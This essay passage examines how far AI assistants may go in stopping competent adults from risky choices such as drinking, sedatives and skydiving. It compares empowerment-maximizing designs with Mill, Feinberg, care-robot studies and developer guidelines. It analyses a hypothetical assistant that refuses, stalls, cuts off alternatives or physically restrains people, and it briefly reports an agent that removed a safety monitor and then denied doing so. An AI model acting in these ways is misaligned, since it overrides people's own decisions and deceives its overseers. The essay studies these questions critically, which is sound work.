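The differences in the first two rows could easily be chance, but those in the last two are too large to be. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, because its calculation of the user's options already allowed for random movement. On this evidence, an assistant that single-mindedly pursues a person's goals can be worse for other people than one that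 keeps the person's options open.

An assistant that maximizes its user's empowerment can leave other people worse off. In a grid simulation, some empowerment assistants pushed boxes towards a bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the round. When the assistant was rewarded for the sum of the two people's empowerment, the bystander gained in 52% of the layouts where there had been a loss, but the user reached fewer goals. The simulated people were simple path-finding programs that never adapted to what the assistant did, so real friends might find a way around the assistant or complain.

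### The choice nobody has tested

None of these experiments let a human choose incapacity for its own sake. The lunar-lander players wanted to land, and the programmers wanted code that ran. The software leader came closest to the drinker, because it chose to enter a corridor with few options, but it did so only to get an apple. It would have lost nothing by getting the apple some other way, whereas the drinker can't have the evening she wants without getting drunk.

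It would be fairly easy to test this directly with a game that offers players a two-minute ride during which the controls do nothing and after which they are no better off. Researchers could count how often an assistant trained on empowerment keeps people off the ride, and vary its horizon and the weight on empowerment to see when it stops doing so. They could also have some players ask for the ride and others fall into it by accident, and check whether the assistant treats the two groups differently. The woman who chose her whisky and the woman with the spiked lemonade had identical scores, which suggests that the assistant would treat both groups the same once the ride had started.

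## How far an assistant may go in protecting a willing person

The assistant in such a game could keep a player off the ride by calling it dull or by locking the gate. Both would preserve the player's options for two minutes, but most players would mind the locked gate far more. Similarly, the drinker's assistant could tell her about Saturday's headache, ask whether she is sure, try to talk her out of it, decline to order the whisky, take the bottle away, or keep her indoors.

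### From a warning to a locked door

The table shows what each view allows when a competent adult knows the risk and has decided to take it. The empowerment column describes the strict assistant, which acts on its predictions of what people will do. The hard paternalist in the last column weighs people's welfare, as Arneson does, and counts enjoyment as part of it.

| Means | Strict empowerment assistant | Mill | Feinberg | Hard paternalist |
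|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Yes, if it may change what the person does | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ask again | Yes, if the question may put them off | Yes | Yes, if there is some sign that the choice isn't voluntary enough | Yes, if a second thought is worth the nuisance |
| Persuade | Yes, by whatever works | Yes | Yes, without manipulation | Yes, if they would be better off |
| Decline to help | Yes, above a 4% chance of drinking, 2% for the sedative, 8% for the skydive | Probably, if they can get it elsewhere | Yes | Yes, but with little reason to refuse the whisky or the skydive |
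| Remove the option | Yes, above the same chances | No | Only while checking | Perhaps the sedative, if the risk to breathing is high |
| Physically obstruct | Yes, for one to four hours | No | Only while checking | Not for an ordinary drink or skydive |

Under all of these views, the assistant may give the person information, but a warning is informative only if it contains something the person doesn't already know. The drinker knows about hangovers, so a reminder every Friday would just be nagging. The skydiver may not have seen the latest wind forecast. A warning would help the man with the sedative most if the assistant had heard of a contaminated batch on sale nearby.

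Asking again is useful when the answer might change. The strict assistant would also ask when it had no doubt about what the person wanted, as long as the question might discourage them, and it would give no weight to their annoyance. If the shop stops delivering at eleven, enough questions would delay the order past then, which would amount to a refusal.

Mill encouraged people to argue with each other about how to live, and Feinberg objected only to subtler kinds of influence. One rough test is whether an appeal would still work if a drinker knew why the assistant had chosen it. Reminding her how she felt last Saturday would probably pass, but bringing up an unrelated worry about her mother because it reliably spoils her taste for whisky would not.

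The figures for physical obstruction come from the simple model with 16 actions. A person held completely still has no empowerment, so each hour of restraint takes away 4 bit-hours. Since an evening's drinking takes away 8.2, the assistant could tie the drinker to a chair for up to two hours if that kept her sober. It could hold the skydiver for just over an hour. It could hold the man with the sedative for four hours, as long as the drug would have kept him helpless, and for longer if it also counted the risk to his life. For a BASE jumper, the limit would be between three and eleven days of waking hours.

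### Why declining to fetch a drink is not coercion

Coercion usually means forcing people to do something or threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. An assistant that openly declines to order whisky does neither. The drinker can still walk to the shop or ask a friend, as she could if she had no assistant. The assistant would be coercing her if it threatened to cancel her grocery order unless she stayed sober.

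The comparison with having no assistant is useful because almost any interference can be described as declining to help. An assistant that "declines" to unlock the front door is locking her in, because without it she would have an ordinary key. One that "declines" to release her money is withholding what she already owns. But if she had no assistant, nobody would bring her whisky, so declining to bring it leaves her no worse off than she would be without one.

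If the assistant refuses, it also has to tell her so while the shop is still open, so that she has a real alternative. If it pretends that the shop has run out, or says at ten that the order is on its way and admits at eleven that it never placed one, she loses the chance to go elsewhere.

The comparison works less well when a person has come to depend on the assistant. Suppose someone gave up her car and closed her shopping accounts because the assistant always did as she asked. When it refuses, she is worse off than if she had never had it. Someone too frail to leave the house may have no other way to get a drink. Refusing to get her one still isn't a threat, but it keeps her from drinking almost as effectively as a lock would.

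The strict assistant has more reason to refuse people who depend on it. Suppose the drinker is certain to drink any whisky she gets. If she has a 90% chance of finding a bottle elsewhere, refusing to order one saves her an expected 0.8 bit-hours. If the assistant is her only source, refusing saves her 7.9 bit-hours. For Mill, dependence is a reason not to refuse, because the refusal then works as a ban.

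The formula also gives the assistant little reason to preserve her other ways of getting things. Empowerment counts different results, so two ways of getting the same bottle onto the same table are worth no more than one reliable way. On a Monday, when the assistant would order whisky for her if she asked, it could close her account with the local shop without lowering her empowerment by this measure. If it then refused on Friday, she would have nowhere else to order from.

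### Emma, Jack and who owns the robot

The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank on the design and ethics of robots, polled people about two invented patients who depend on care robots. Emma is a 68-year-old alcoholic who is too frail to fetch things for herself. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she tells her robot to bring her an alcoholic drink. Jack, who is 42 and severely obese, has lost the use of his right side after a stroke. His doctor has advised a healthy diet, but he tells his robot to bring him junk food.

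Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll that received 325 responses. In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey the patient at least some of the time if the patient owned it. Fewer than half thought so if someone else owned it, such as a hospital or a worried relative. Almost half of those who said a robot should always obey a patient who owned it said it should never obey one who didn't. Yet respondents split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should matter.

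These figures are weak evidence of what the public thinks. The respondents volunteered, and people who answer polls about robot ethics may well differ from everyone else. The same people judged both kinds of ownership, which may have encouraged them to treat the difference as important. Emma is an alcoholic who is ignoring her doctor, and respondents might be more willing to let a robot serve someone who drinks heavily on an occasional Friday.

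Still, the shift is large, and none of the theories in the table would explain it, because Emma's health and her right to decide are the same whoever bought the robot. Respondents may have thought of the robot as an employee whose duties depend on who hired it. If so, the drinker's case is less clear than it looks, because she may pay a subscription for an assistant that a company runs on its own computers, or an insurer that has its own reasons for wanting her sober may supply it free.

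Some written comments proposed compromises. One respondent suggested the robot refuse once or twice, with some "caring rhetoric", and then obey. This resembles the repeated confirmations that Heitzig and Potham analysed, but the robot would be trying to change Emma's mind rather than find out what she wants. Another respondent thought the patient and the doctor should program the robot together, which would settle the matter before the next request for a drink.

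### When a robot nurse uses force

Psychologists have run controlled experiments on a more extreme means, forcing medicine on a patient. For *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues recruited 135 visitors to a public library in Finland and gave them a story set in 2035. A patient refuses medicine that would help but isn't strictly necessary, and a doctor has ordered the nurse to make sure the patient takes it. Each participant read one of four versions, in which the nurse was a human or a robot and either forced the medicine on the patient or respected the refusal. Participants then rated the nurse's conduct on a seven-point scale.

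Participants thought better of nurses who respected the refusal. They judged the human and robot nurses about equally for leaving the patient alone, but rated the robot almost a point lower than the human for using force. Three larger experiments also found that people minded force more from a robot. This gap did not clearly depend on whether the patient later lived or died, or on whether the supervising doctor was a human or an AI.

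These results are a good reason to be cautious about letting a machine hold the skydiver back. They are less relevant to withholding the whisky, because forcing medicine on someone is a greater intrusion than keeping a bottle from them. Doing nothing would also have respected the patient's wish to be left alone, but it would go against the wishes of the drinker, who wants the assistant to do something for her.

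Laakasuo and colleagues also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, about the version in which the robot uses force. Most reacted with fear or aversion, mainly because the patient had lost control. This struck many of them so strongly that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Some thought force from a human would be worse because a human would know what they were doing, but many pointed out that a patient could at least ask a human nurse for reasons. An assistant that refuses a request could partly address this concern by giving its reasons and naming a person who can overrule it.

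A few of the residents who needed the most care reacted less strongly, supposing they "would get used to anything". So if someone like Emma stops complaining about her robot's refusals, she may still disagree with them.

People also distinguish between degrees of pressure. An earlier study by Vanderelst and Willems, which Laakasuo and colleagues cite, found that people generally disapprove of care robots that violate a patient's autonomy. Their disapproval varied with whether the robot repeated a request to take medicine or gave the medicine by force, and with whether the patient had acute schizophrenia or slightly poor eyesight.

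### Instructions given sober

Suppose the drinker tells her assistant at seven o'clock to pour her no more than three glasses, whatever she says later. If she demands a fourth at ten and the assistant refuses, the refusal is hard to call paternalistic, because she consented to it in advance. The difficulty is deciding which of her later remarks can count as withdrawing that consent.

A sensible rule would let a drinker tighten the limit she has set at any time but loosen it only when sober. If she asks for a fourth glass, the assistant reminds her of the limit she set at seven o'clock and offers to discuss a new one in the morning. This fits Feinberg's view that safe choices need to be less fully voluntary than risky ones.

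The assistant also needs a way to tell when the earlier instruction takes over. Counting her glasses is a better test than estimating from her speech how drunk she is, because she can check the count herself. If the assistant judged by her speech, it might declare her drunk whenever she disagreed with it.

Telling the assistant not to pour drinks is much safer than telling it to lock the door. If she overlooked something, the first instruction would only deprive her of a drink, but the second could trap her in a fire or with a friend who needs a doctor. If she worries about wandering off at midnight, she could ask the assistant to wake one of the friends staying with her.

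The man with the sedative has even more reason to plan ahead, since nobody will be able to wake him for part of the evening. He could tell the assistant to call an ambulance if his breathing slows below a certain rate, even if he mumbles that he is fine. Someone afraid of the police might instead tell it never to call anyone. The assistant should then ask, before the person takes the dose, whether they mean this even if they would otherwise die, because they may well have been thinking only of false alarms.

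The skydiver might tell her assistant on Thursday to cancel Sunday's jump if the wind is above a certain speed. If she looks at the forecast on Sunday and decides to go anyway, the assistant should let her. She is as clear-headed on Sunday as she was on Thursday, so her earlier decision shouldn't override the later one. The drinker's limit should override her later decision only because she set it before the whisky affected her judgement.

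The strict empowerment assistant would use these instructions only to predict what people will do. When the drinker sets a limit of three glasses, it predicts that she will almost certainly drink at least one, so it refuses her the first. She would be more likely to get a drink if she told it she planned to stay sober.

People who learned this would hide their plans, which could be dangerous for the man with the sedative. Suppose that from an evening on the drug he loses 16 bit-hours to incapacity and another 16 to the risk that he stops breathing, and that someone watching him would halve that risk. Taking the packet away once saves 32 bit-hours. But if he then hides his later doses, he loses an extra 8 bit-hours each time because nobody is watching, and four such evenings cancel the saving. An empowerment assistant that looked far enough ahead might therefore let him take the drug so that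 he keeps telling it when he does.

### What developers ask of their assistants

There is no evidence that any leading AI company trains its assistant to maximize empowerment. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed deploying models that "empower developers and users" among the company's aims, but it used the word in its everyday sense. The companies do publish rules about risky personal choices, and most are closer to Mill and Feinberg than to the strict assistant.

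According to Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, if someone wants to do something legal but very dangerous, Anthropic wants its assistant, Claude, to respect that the decision is theirs, though Claude may express concern. Anthropic's January 2026 edition contains the same passage. This guidance clearly covers the skydiver, and presumably the drinker too.

The man with the sedative gets less latitude. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to take care when helping people commit minor crimes that harm only themselves, such as mild drug use. So an illegal dose would call for more caution than a legal BASE jump, even if the jump were far more likely to kill. Neither Mill's principle nor Feinberg's test supports that ordering. A company has other reasons for it, and the constitution openly counts legal and reputational harm to Anthropic against an action.

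Under the constitution, consent is one consideration among several. Claude is also supposed to weigh how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, and how vulnerable the person may be. Feinberg would not weigh the harm again once a choice had passed his test of voluntariness, but Claude has to make an overall judgement, which in an extreme case could go against a fully voluntary choice. Still, Claude is not supposed to treat refusing as automatically safe, because Askell and Carlsmith count unhelpfulness as a real downside.

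They also suggest that Claude imagine a thousand different people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. This makes sense when a stranger asks about doses, since some of the thousand may be in danger, but less sense when the assistant has known the drinker for years. Like a law, a single policy for a thousand people would restrict those who know what they are doing in order to protect the others.

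Two other passages apply here. Under the first, Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only in ways that are accurate and relevant, which would rule out raising the worry about the drinker's mother. Under the second, Claude should be warier of requests to unlock behaviour than of requests to be more conservative. Askell and Carlsmith were thinking mainly of users who pretend to have more authority than they do, but the same asymmetry would suit a drinker who, while sober, set her limit at seven.

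OpenAI revised its rules on October 29, 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes them around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That could favour either keeping the drinker sober, since she will understand and act less well after six whiskies, or letting her choose.

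The new text fairly clearly favors choice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". For example, if a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model may raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it should not act as though the user has already made a choice it only expects them to make later.

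Under this rule, GPT could ask the drinker whether she will be glad of the whisky on Saturday, but could not refuse her the whisky on the grounds that it expected her to regret it. The strict assistant also acts on a prediction, but it predicts her drinking, not her regret. OpenAI's rule is harder to apply at midnight, when she has already made two conflicting decisions. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases.

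### What assistants do in practice

Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new rules. Constantin adds that OpenAI had reported a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

The study of conversations with Claude by Sharma and colleagues gives some idea of how an assistant treats people's personal decisions. Conversations that could seriously distort a user's beliefs, values or actions were rare. The most common kind, those that could distort beliefs, made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health, subjects that would include drinking and dangerous sports.

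In some conversations the assistant acted as a moral arbiter. It called a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without first helping them work out what they valued. An assistant would be doing the same to the drinker if it judged her character because she gets drunk on a Friday. Mill would let it give its opinion, but she may give that opinion more weight than a friend's because she consults the assistant all day.

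Some users wanted to be told what to do. They called the assistant "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for basic daily decisions, and sometimes asked it to discipline them. Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose to give up authority. A drinker who asks her assistant every Friday whether she may have a whisky might like the ritual. But if she no longer has a view of her own, giving her permission does little for her autonomy, and the assistant would do better to ask what she wants.

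The evidence has limits. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because transcripts seldom show what people did afterwards, although some users returned to say they regretted sending messages the assistant had written. Their analysis of user feedback over time ends in late 2025, so newer models may behave differently. In an ordinary chat, an assistant can warn, question, persuade or decline, but it cannot take away a bottle. To find out what an assistant would do with the drinker's keys, researchers would have to give it control of a door and have someone who sounds drunk ask to go out.
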